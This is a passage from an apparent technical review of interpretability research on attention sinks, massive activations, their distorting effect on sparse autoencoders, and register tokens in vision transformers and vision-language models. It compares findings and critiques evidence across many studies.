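Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a unit vector shared by all the affected entries, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Each input to this block has 4,096 entries, and normalization gives it a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096. The squared term averages 1 for inputs in random directions and reaches 4,096 for an input that points exactly along $s$. A token whose input points close to $s$ therefore gets very large values in all the affected entries, while most tokens get ordinary ones. The first token is a likely candidate because it can attend only to itself, which makes its early vectors highly predictable.

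*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that certain feed-forward networks write the massive activations and that the residual stream preserves them. But it finds that an explanation proposed earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

Normalization also helps to turn the large values into a sink. Take a vector of 4,096 entries in which two equal 1,000 and the rest are around 1. Its length is about 1,416, so rescaling it to 64 leaves the two large entries at about 45 and shrinks the others to about 0.045. The next attention layer receives almost the same input whatever the token originally was, so it computes almost the same key, and the model can learn queries for other tokens that point towards that key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. Its attention scores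 are still high because the angle between query and key is small. The first token's values are also short, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations begin at one layer and that sinks consistently appear in the layers after it. It concludes that sinks are a consequence of the first token's vector becoming nearly constant, not an artefact of softmax. However, it also reports a sink in the layer where the massive activations begin. Massive activations can't have caused that sink, because the feed-forward network produces them after attention has already run in that layer.

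Sun and colleagues found that a different arrangement of normalization can suppress massive activations while attention sinks remain, so a model can form sinks without massive activations. Sinks are useful because of the softmax constraint, and most current models produce them through massive activations.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence for this link from models that mix full softmax attention with linear attention, which requires less computation. When full attention layers are rare, the large values appear as isolated spikes just before them. As full attention layers become more frequent, the spikes join into the long plateau seen in ordinary models. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spikes occurred mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop.

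### What sinks do for the model

The simplest explanation for a sink is that it lets a head do nothing. The apostrophe head fits this explanation well, as do the short value vectors of first tokens in general. OpenAI's GPT OSS models fit it less well. Each of their heads has a learned option to assign weight to no token, so they would hardly need a sink at the BOS token if its only purpose were to avoid unwanted output. Yet they still have sinks and massive activations there.

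Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing. Every round of attention blends information from different tokens, and in a deep model with a long context the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. However, removing that token also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which may account for some of the extra spread. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Results from the Llama 3.1 family and their own training runs matched this prediction, and are better evidence for the theory than the word-change test.

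The explanations that sinks let heads do nothing and that they limit mixing are compatible, since a network in which many heads do nothing will mix less. Researchers disagree about whether sinks are necessary. Barbero and colleagues consider them necessary for learning from long contexts. Sun and colleagues could suppress either sinks or massive activations without harming language modelling, and they suggest that sinks steer some heads towards nearby tokens. If suppressing sinks is also harmless in the largest models and at the longest contexts, sinks are one way to limit mixing and a model can learn another.

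A sink could also store information and distribute it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "broadcast" function from doing nothing. Many tokens attend to the same place in both cases, so the attention maps look the same, but the value vectors differ. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token and still outputs almost nothing, that token's value vector must be close to zero. If the value vector is of ordinary size, the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in image models, where any token can gather information from the whole input.

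A BOS token in a language model can't store information about the prompt because its vector is the same in every prompt, so it can only supply a constant. A full stop later in the text could store information about the words before it.

An experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* supports the idea that massive activations act as a constant. Delisle and Tan computed the first principal component (PC1) of a middle layer's activations, the direction along which they vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 mainly reflects the BOS token's large values. Replacing every token's value along PC1 with the overall average raised the model's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but replacing it with the average for that token's position in the text left the loss at 2.60. The model therefore depends heavily on the large value at the start of the text, but hardly at all on how values along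 PC1 vary between prompts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average for each position still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so a fixed value for each position was not enough.

### Sinks that appear in the middle layers

Some attention sinks, called secondary sinks, form in much later layers than the first token's. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 11 model families on long mathematical reasoning texts. In DeepSeek-14B, the BOS token and the two template tokens after it become sinks in early layers and remain sinks through most of the network. The tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behave normally until layer 22, where a feed-forward network turns their vectors towards the BOS token's direction and makes them far longer. The vectors of tokens that will become secondary sinks already form a separate cluster by layer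 19.

These secondary sinks draw less attention than the BOS token and last for between 2 and 22 layers. They are stronger and last for more layers when the feed-forward network writes a vector with a larger norm. Secondary sinks tend to emerge where the BOS sink is weakest, so they may compensate for it, though the evidence is only correlational.

Apart from DeepSeek-14B, Wong and colleagues found them in six families, all from the Qwen line. They are weak or absent in small base models and stronger after extensive training on mathematics. CodeLlama and several other families have none, and it is unclear why.

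Secondary sinks can leave abnormal vectors in the data even after a researcher excludes the first token. They can appear at any position, usually on tokens with little meaning, and a token can be a sink at some layers but not others. Wong and colleagues detect them by flagging any vector whose cosine similarity to the BOS token's vector at the same layer is above 0.95. This check takes little computation, and researchers could run it before collecting activations for other studies.

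### One long vector can dominate a layer

The entropy of a prompt's activations falls in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, as described in the previous section. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to massive activations. Its main comparison tests Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B on 7,500 school mathematics problems. As the BOS token's vector grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its normal length, entropy falls and most heads develop a sink. Within each model, this happens at the same layer for every prompt.

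Changes in the BOS vector's length correlated more strongly with changes in entropy (−0.9 on average) than with changes in the share of heads that have a sink (0.58 on average).

The link with entropy is largely a matter of algebra. Put the vectors of one layer into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS token's vector $x_0$, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value of $X$, written $\sigma_1$, satisfies

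$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The proof takes one step. The square of the largest singular value is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the BOS token contributes all of $M$, and every other token contributes $\lVert x_i \rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The best direction must do at least as well.

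Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, one with a vector of length 1,000 and 99 with vectors of length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99 × 100 = 9,900. Even if the other 99 vectors are all at right angles to the long one, so that $\alpha$ is 0, the share of squared length along one direction is at least

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}009{,}900} \approx 99.0\%$$

The entropy can then be at most about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.6 for 100 tokens. It would be close to zero even if the other 99 tokens were as varied as in any other layer.

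Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing at least a hundred times longer. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink dropped from at least 85 per cent to zero. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in stages, and entropy recovered fully only when the researchers removed every stage. In some models, the sinks survived even though entropy recovered.

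This kind of intervention can damage a model severely. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part of one early feed-forward output in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.8 that would result from guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. The experiment on Llama 3 8B shows that the large values produce the low entropy, but it probably can't show how a working model would behave without them. Learning that requires training a model differently from the start, as Sun and colleagues did.

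### Mixing, compressing and refining

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the rise and fall of massive activations to divide a model's depth into three phases:

- In roughly the first 20 per cent of layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens.
- From about 20 to 85 per cent, massive activations are present, most heads have sinks, and the vectors are "compressed" in the sense of having low entropy.
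- In the last 15 per cent, the BOS token's vector and the others become similar in length. Many heads now attend to a particular position, such as the current token or the one before it, and the model refines its prediction of the next token.

The boundaries are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the model produces the same imbalance by shortening every one except the BOS token's. A researcher can locate the boundaries in a particular model by plotting the length of the BOS vector at each layer, which is more reliable than assuming they fall at 20 and 85 per cent.

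Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use too strong a term when they call mixing in the middle phase "halted". Their measure of how widely heads spread their attention drops from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4, so a good deal of information could still move between tokens. A head also counts as having a sink when 30 per cent of its attention goes to the BOS token, and the other 70 per cent may still be useful.

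The phases match some differences between tasks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each layer, accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. Next-token prediction improved up to the last layer, most sharply near the end. In larger models, multiple-choice accuracy, measured with the logit lens, stayed flat until about halfway through the layers and then rose. The researchers conclude that classification benefits from compression, while generating text needs the later refinement.

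Entropy is low in the same middle layers that work best for classification, but compression may not be the reason they work best. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on middle-layer activations from eight models. Removing PC1 from the activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. A classifier that saw only PC1 reached 38 to 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 to 86 per cent for the full activation. In these tests, PC1, the direction responsible for the low entropy, contributed almost nothing to classification. The advantage of middle layers probably comes from the other directions, which entropy measured over all tokens barely reflects. Recomputing the entropy without the abnormally long vectors would show whether the remaining tokens are compressed at all.

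### Why important SAE features fail to recur

Massive activations also distort SAEs. A few huge vectors account for most of the potential squared error in an SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE learns to reconstruct those vectors first.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layer of ten models, from GPT-2 and Pythia-70M up to Llama-3.1-70B, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE could use at most 64 features per token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. To rank the features by importance, they set each one to zero and measured how much the language model's loss increased.

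In five of the models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. (The per-model results for the same five models give a slightly wider range, 4 to 13 per cent.) In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart. This is surprising because one would expect the most important features to recur most reliably, since the model and the data should determine them most strongly.

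The cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. In these five models, PC1 accounts for more than 93 per cent of the variance. Let $v$ be its direction and suppose the SAE has to produce $a v$, where $a$ is a positive number. It could use one feature that points along $v$. It could also use two tilted features,

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. Giving each a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ makes the $u$ parts cancel and leaves exactly $a v$. Different choices of $u$ and $\theta$ give different features with the same perfect result, so the random seed decides which ones an SAE ends up with.

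Cancellation also makes these features look important. Removing one of the two features leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is $8.3a^2$ when $\theta$ is 80 degrees. Removing both leaves an error of only $a^2$. A large rise in the loss may therefore come from disrupting the cancellation rather than from losing something the model needs. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, and this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

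Only about 1 per cent of features, between 38 and 106 per model, jointly rebuild PC1. This helps reconcile the finding with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and recurrence. The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look for features to study.

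The result also depends partly on how one measures importance. Setting a feature to zero is a drastic change. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's strength with one it takes elsewhere, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. But only 27.5 per cent did in Pythia-1.4B, so a gentler test doesn't always remove the problem.

The problem does not affect every model or layer. In the two Gemma-2 models, PC1 explains 70 to 78 per cent of the variance, and about 90 per cent of the top 50 features recur. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains 93 per cent of the variance at layer 12 but only 11 per cent at the last layer, where 96 per cent of the top features recur without any correction. The middle layers that researchers tend to prefer are most at risk.

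### How a score of 99.96 per cent hides a large error

The usual quality score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), splits into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

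The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888 per cent of the variance, leaving 0.112 per cent outside it. The SAE explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance but misses 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 (0.037 out of 0.112), where nearly all the information about the text is likely to be.

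Some published SAEs have the same problem. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, the error outside PC1 was typically about 2.1 times the overall error. The two errors were nearly equal for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. In OpenAI's case, this is because its method first rescales every activation to the same length. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was about 99 on all tokens. At the early and middle layers, it fell to about 1.03 without the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors, which its developers had also left out of training.

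### Dropping tokens, removing PC1 or penalizing size

The easiest remedy is to leave out the first position. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer without it:

| Model | All tokens (%) | Without the first position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
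| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Excluding the first position works well for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual BOS token. It fails for Pythia and Qwen, where other tokens also have very long vectors. The two Llama rows show that a tokenizer setting can determine whether it works. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first position reduced PC1's share only from 77 to 67 per cent, while excluding all special tokens reduced it to 15 per cent. It is safer to identify abnormal tokens by vector length than by position.

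The drawback of filtering by length is that the SAE never learns to reconstruct the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the long vectors and then used its reconstructions for every token. The model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. An SAE trained this way can describe ordinary tokens, but anyone who inserts it into a running model has to pass the long vectors through unchanged.

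Delisle and Tan propose a bypass, which subtracts each activation's PC1 component before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the bypass raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also reduced the error outside PC1, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 per cent in the other models. Excluding features that overlap with PC1 from an existing SAE's importance ranking gave similar recurrence (77.5–96 per cent) without retraining, but it leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.

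The corrected rankings can identify more useful features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking but worked in 37.5 per cent of cases with the bypass. In Qwen-2.5-7B it worked in only 2 per cent, although nearly all of that model's top features now recurred, so a feature can recur in every run and still have little control over the target behaviour.

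Bypassing PC1 doesn't fix most other weaknesses of SAEs. The new SAEs still leave 11 to 28 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and only 44 to 68 per cent of features across the whole set recur, about the same as before. Automatically written descriptions of the top features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that Llama's PC1 features respond almost only to the BOS token, which makes them easy to describe. The bypass also doesn't explain what PC1 does, so it doesn't help researchers understand the sinks themselves.

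The remaining option is to penalize the total strength of the features during training. Rebuilding $a v$ takes a total strength of $a$ with one feature along $v$ and $a/\cos\theta$ with the two tilted features, which is always more. The penalty therefore favours features that line up with PC1. In GPT-2, it raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1 per cent. An older type of SAE that already includes such a penalty reached 95 to 100 per cent recurrence in all eight models tested.

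The strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully, because the same penalty left almost no features active in another set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings. Even where it worked, 73 per cent of the top 50 features still overlapped with PC1, and the number of such features grew from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE. A researcher would get nearly the same list from every run, but most of the list would still concern the massive activations. The quality score remained misleading, since this SAE explained 99.5 per cent of the total variance but missed 14 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

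## Patch, class and register tokens in vision models

In vision transformers, a few tokens also have abnormally long vectors, and many of these tokens are patch tokens. These models have no causal mask, so a patch token can gather information from the whole image. A researcher who assumes that each patch token describes its own small square may therefore misinterpret some of them.

### High-norm patches and the first registers

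DINO, an image model trained without labels, has clean attention maps, and a method called LOST can use its features to find objects in unlabelled pictures. DINO's successor, DINOv2, was good at segmenting images and estimating depth, but LOST performed poorly with it. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small number of patch tokens whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These are known as high-norm or outlier patches (the norm of a vector is its length).

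In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, 2.37 per cent of patch tokens were outliers. They began to separate from the other patch tokens around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. Most lay in plain background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what information these tokens held. The probes identified the position of an ordinary patch 41.7 per cent of the time but that of an outlier only 22.8 per cent of the time, and they reconstructed an outlier's pixels less accurately. The researchers also classified whole pictures from a single token. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1 per cent with a randomly chosen ordinary patch, 79.1 per cent with a randomly chosen outlier and 87.3 per cent with the class token. On ImageNet,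 a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, outliers were only about 3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary patches.

The researchers concluded that large models learn to recognize patches with redundant content and reuse them to store information about the whole image. They therefore added register tokens to store this information instead. Each register token enters the model with a learned value, takes part in attention like any other token, and is left out of the output. Models trained with registers had no outlier patches. LOST's success rate on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

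A further test on the aircraft data suggests that registers took over the outliers' role. Outliers gave 73.3 per cent accuracy in a model without registers, and the register gave 71.1 per cent in a model with one. Ordinary patches were about equally uninformative in both models.

### Adding registers without retraining

Two years later, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the neurons responsible for the long vectors. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, these vectors appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and attention then concentrates on them, much as in language models. Fewer than ten neurons in that network were consistently very active at the positions of the long vectors. They found similar neurons in the layers just before, copied each one's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere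 else. The long vector then appeared on the chosen patch. The same edit with random neurons had little effect.

The long vector can also be moved to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues appended an extra token filled with zeros and moved the neurons' activations there, which gave DINOv2 a working register even though it was trained without one. LOST's success rate rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of a version trained with registers. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off in OpenCLIP without moving the activations, its ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20 per cent. The large values evidently have to be present somewhere for the model to work well, but they don't have to be on any particular patch.

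Moving an outlier onto a patch also changes how the patch affects the model's answer. CLIP models often misclassify an object when the name of a different object is written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written words, the success rate of such attacks fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about the same as after painting over the words. This is stronger evidence than the probes that an outlier loses its local content, because the words no longer affected the answer.

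### Which models have informative outliers

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the classification test on more models. They defined outliers as the 2 per cent of patch tokens with the longest output vectors and trained a classifier on one token per image:

| Model | Ordinary patch (%) | High-norm patch (%) | Class token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
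| DINOv2 giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT3 medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| Swin small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

(Swin and PVT have no class token, so their last column uses the average of all patches.)

The original finding holds well for the first three models but not for DINOv2 small, which has no real outliers, so its "high-norm" patches are just the longest of an ordinary set. Swin and PVT process the image at several resolutions, and PVT's longest vectors carry less information about the category than its other vectors do.

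Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a patch can draw a lot of attention without having a long vector. DINOv2 large had strong spots in its attention maps but much cleaner maps of vector length. The choice of layer may explain part of this, because they measured length at the last layer. Jiang and colleagues looked for outliers in the same model one layer earlier, since the longest vectors shrink in the last layer. A researcher who screens for outliers only at the output could miss them.

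### Concepts that only registers carry

Registers solved a practical problem, but it was unclear what information they held. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features, which they call concepts, on the base-sized DINOv2 with four registers. The model outputs 261 tokens for each image (256 patches, a class token and the four registers), and the SAE describes each token with about eight concepts.

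The researchers then measured each concept's footprint, which is how its activation is distributed over token positions across 1.4 million images. They summarized each footprint by its entropy, calculated from the share of the concept's total activation at each position. The formula is the same as for the entropy of a prompt's activations. A concept that is equally active at all 261 positions has an entropy of $\log 261 \approx 5.6$. One that is active only on the four registers, and equally on each, has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, and one confined to a single position has an entropy of 0.

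Most concepts had high entropy. Among the rest, some marked a region of the image, such as the left or bottom edge, and hundreds appeared only on registers. The register-only concepts that Fel and colleagues inspected responded to lighting, motion blur, reflections, lens effects and artistic style rather than to objects.

Only one concept was exclusive to the class token. It was active in every image and seems to do little more than identify the token. The class token is still informative, since it gives the best classification accuracy in every model that has one. But a concept such as "rabbit" doesn't count as exclusive if patches also use it. The class token also supplies only one in 261 of the SAE's training vectors, so learning directions that only this token uses does little to lower the SAE's training loss.

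### What a patch-only study would miss

Hundreds of concepts are at most about 3 per cent of the dictionary's 32,000, so a researcher who trained an SAE only on patches would still find most of them. But the missing concepts would all be of one kind, and the researcher might conclude that DINOv2 has no dedicated representation of blur or lighting.

Some of this information is also in the patches, in a form that is harder to use. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tested this in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* by training decoders to rebuild images from the outputs of frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. One decoder received all the patches, and the other also received four registers. Adding the registers lowered a standard measure of the mismatch between real and rebuilt images by 9.5 per cent for DINOv2 and 5.2 per cent for DINOv3. A linear probe on the average patch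 explained 73.5 per cent of the variance in an image's mean colour, and adding the registers raised this to 82 per cent.

They also kept a picture's patches but replaced its registers with another picture's. The brightness of the rebuilt image moved towards that of the other picture in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure related to blur did so in all 20. These swaps show what a decoder can learn to take from registers, but not whether DINOv2 uses the information the same way. Another small network could partly predict the registers from the patches, although the true registers gave better reconstructions than the predicted ones.

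Registers seem to add almost nothing to the classification of objects. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on the class token and the average of the patch tokens from three DINOv2 models. Including the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and lowered it in two of the three models. Leaving out registers is therefore reasonable in a study of what objects a model recognizes, but risky in one about image quality, lighting or style.

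Registers also affect how to read attention maps. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can take its information from the registers instead of the patches. If it gives 80 per cent of its attention to registers, for example, a map of the remaining 20 per cent may follow the object neatly yet leave out most of what the class token receives.

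### Concepts that appear everywhere except on the object

Studying only patches has another problem, because a concept can be active in one part of a picture but depend on another. Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which were among the three most important concepts for several ImageNet categories, including rabbit, fox and cat. In a picture of a rabbit on a lawn, such a concept is active on the grass and inactive on the rabbit. Removing the rabbit deactivates the concept on the grass.

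This concept is active on the lawn but depends on the rabbit, as Fel and colleagues found by covering parts of the image. They interpret it as a kind of negation, roughly "the object is in the picture but not here." Attention makes this possible, since by the later layers every grass patch has had many chances to receive information about the rabbit. Someone who saw only a heatmap of the concept would naturally conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by their background.

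*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports similar results from a different model. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token's lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7 per cent of images. The figure for a convolutional network was 68.4 per cent, using the average over the image in place of the class token. Deleting the most similar half of the patches from the input did not reduce accuracy, while deleting patches with low similarity reduced it sharply. Background patches therefore often had the vectors most similar to the class token's, but the model did not need their pixels to recognize the category.

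Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation". They argue that training on one label per image gives the model no reason to keep information about an object in the object's own patches, and that background patches are plentiful. Registers removed the long vectors but did not solve the problem, as the share of images in which the most similar patch lay on the object fell from 42.7 to 41.5 per cent. Patch tokens may therefore fail to describe their own part of the image even when there are no outliers.

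### Are register features 150 times more important?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of registers and outlier patches in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They used two small DINOv2 models, one with registers and one without. They trained one SAE on the first model's registers and another on the second model's outlier patches, both at layer 8. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, put the altered activations back into the model and measured how much the model's representation changed.

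Removing register features reduced the cosine similarity to the original representation by 48.17 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for outlier features. Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important than outlier features for keeping the representation stable. They also conclude that registers hold high-level meaning, while outliers hold texture and background structure.

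The first difficulty is that, in the same results, removing the five least active register features reduced similarity by 47.05 per cent, almost as much as removing the five most active ones. The SAEs allow six active features per token. If both groups of five came from those six, they shared at least four features, so nearly equal results would be expected. If the least active group instead included inactive features, setting those to zero changed nothing, and much of the drop must have come from replacing the registers with the SAE's imperfect copies, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting the copies without removing any features would show how much they reduce similarity by themselves. In either case, the 48 per cent drop is weak evidence of what particular features mean.

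Varma and colleagues also replaced whole registers with an average. Replacing one had almost no effect (a drop of about 0.01), but replacing a second increased the drop to about 0.50. Beyond that point, the same five SAE features were the most active regardless of the image. They take this as a sign that registers have a general stabilizing role. This fits the damage Jiang and colleagues caused by switching off the neurons responsible for the long vectors, but it fits less well with the claim that registers matter because of their high-level meaning.

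How to interpret the jump depends on which average they used. Averaging each register over many images would preserve whatever stays the same from image to image, including any very large values, so the damage would suggest that image-specific content matters after all. Averaging over all four registers would also erase the differences between them.

The comparison is also between two different models, and the one without registers probably has no real outliers. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest model sizes, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in DINOv2 small. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 per cent of patches with the longest vectors, and any model has such patches. Layer 8 could be different, since both earlier studies mainly measured vectors at the output, but there is no evidence of that so far.

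In an image cut into 256 patches, 2.37 per cent is about six patches. Changing six fairly ordinary patches would probably have little effect on the whole image's representation, whatever they contain. A fairer test would use one large DINOv2 model without trained registers. Researchers could ablate its outlier patches, move the long vectors to an added token as Jiang and colleagues did, and then ablate that token in the same way.

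### Global information or texture?

According to Darcet and colleagues, outlier patches hold information about the whole image, while Varma and colleagues describe them as a "texture sink" that collects structural and textural information and keeps it from interfering with the rest.

The main evidence for the first account is that a classifier can often name the object in a picture from a single outlier patch. Three research groups have found this in models trained in three different ways. The main evidence for the second comes from Varma and colleagues, who collected the image patches on which each outlier feature was most active and had a vision-language model describe them. The descriptions mostly mentioned background and texture. But outliers tend to lie in plain background areas, so captions of those patches would mention background regardless of what information the tokens held. An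 "Elsewhere" concept would get the same kind of caption, even though it depends on the object.

Varma and colleagues checked the captions by mapping the activations into the space of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found a similar organization. This makes it less likely that the captioning model was wrong, but it does not show that a large model's outliers hold texture instead of information about the object. Outliers are also worse than ordinary patches for reconstructing their own pixels, which counts against the idea that they store local texture.

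The accounts are easier to reconcile if "texture" means the look of the whole image. When Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder on the four registers alone, it recovered some of a picture's colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that registers hold smooth, scene-level information. Its main evidence is indirect. Hong, Wang and colleagues measured smoothness along the entries of the token's vector, not across the picture, and this measure correlated only moderately with the smoothness of the image.

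The evidence favours the first account for large DINOv2 models, OpenCLIP and DeiT3. "Global information" then covers both the category of the main object and the overall appearance of the scene. This also explains why Varma and colleagues found object-related features on registers while Fel and colleagues emphasized lighting and style. Fel and colleagues described concepts found only on registers, which excludes object concepts that also appear on patches.

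### Visual sinks in vision-language models

Most models that answer questions about pictures pass the output of a vision transformer to a language model as a series of visual tokens. Either part can produce attention sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds in LLaVA-7B. The vision transformer typically produced three to five visual tokens per image with very long vectors. While the language model was writing its answer, each of these received on average 1.13 per cent of the attention, compared with 0.15 per cent for an ordinary visual token. Other visual tokens became sinks only inside the language model, where they received 1.27 per cent each. The two kinds had their large values in different entries of the vector.

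The inherited sinks seem to summarize the picture. Luo and colleagues passed visual tokens through the language model without letting any token attend to them, then looked at the words the model predicted from each. For 300 pictures of cats, the inherited sinks tended to produce words related to cats, and other visual tokens did so much less often. Using only the inherited sinks as visual input worked well for questions about simple scenes as a whole, but removing them improved answers to questions about small details in complex pictures.

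Kang and colleagues had earlier found that masking visual sinks had little effect and that moving the attention they receive to other tokens helped. Luo and colleagues point out that Kang and colleagues identified sinks by the large entries typical of the language model, and so may have mixed the two kinds of sink.

Another result suggests that the information in inherited sinks is often available elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors in the image encoder of a different LLaVA model to an added register, which they did not pass on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The patches that had held the long vectors may have regained useful local detail, which could have made up for some loss. The change made the language model's attention maps easier to interpret, since attention no longer gathered on a few unrelated spots.

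### Template tokens as registers in image generators

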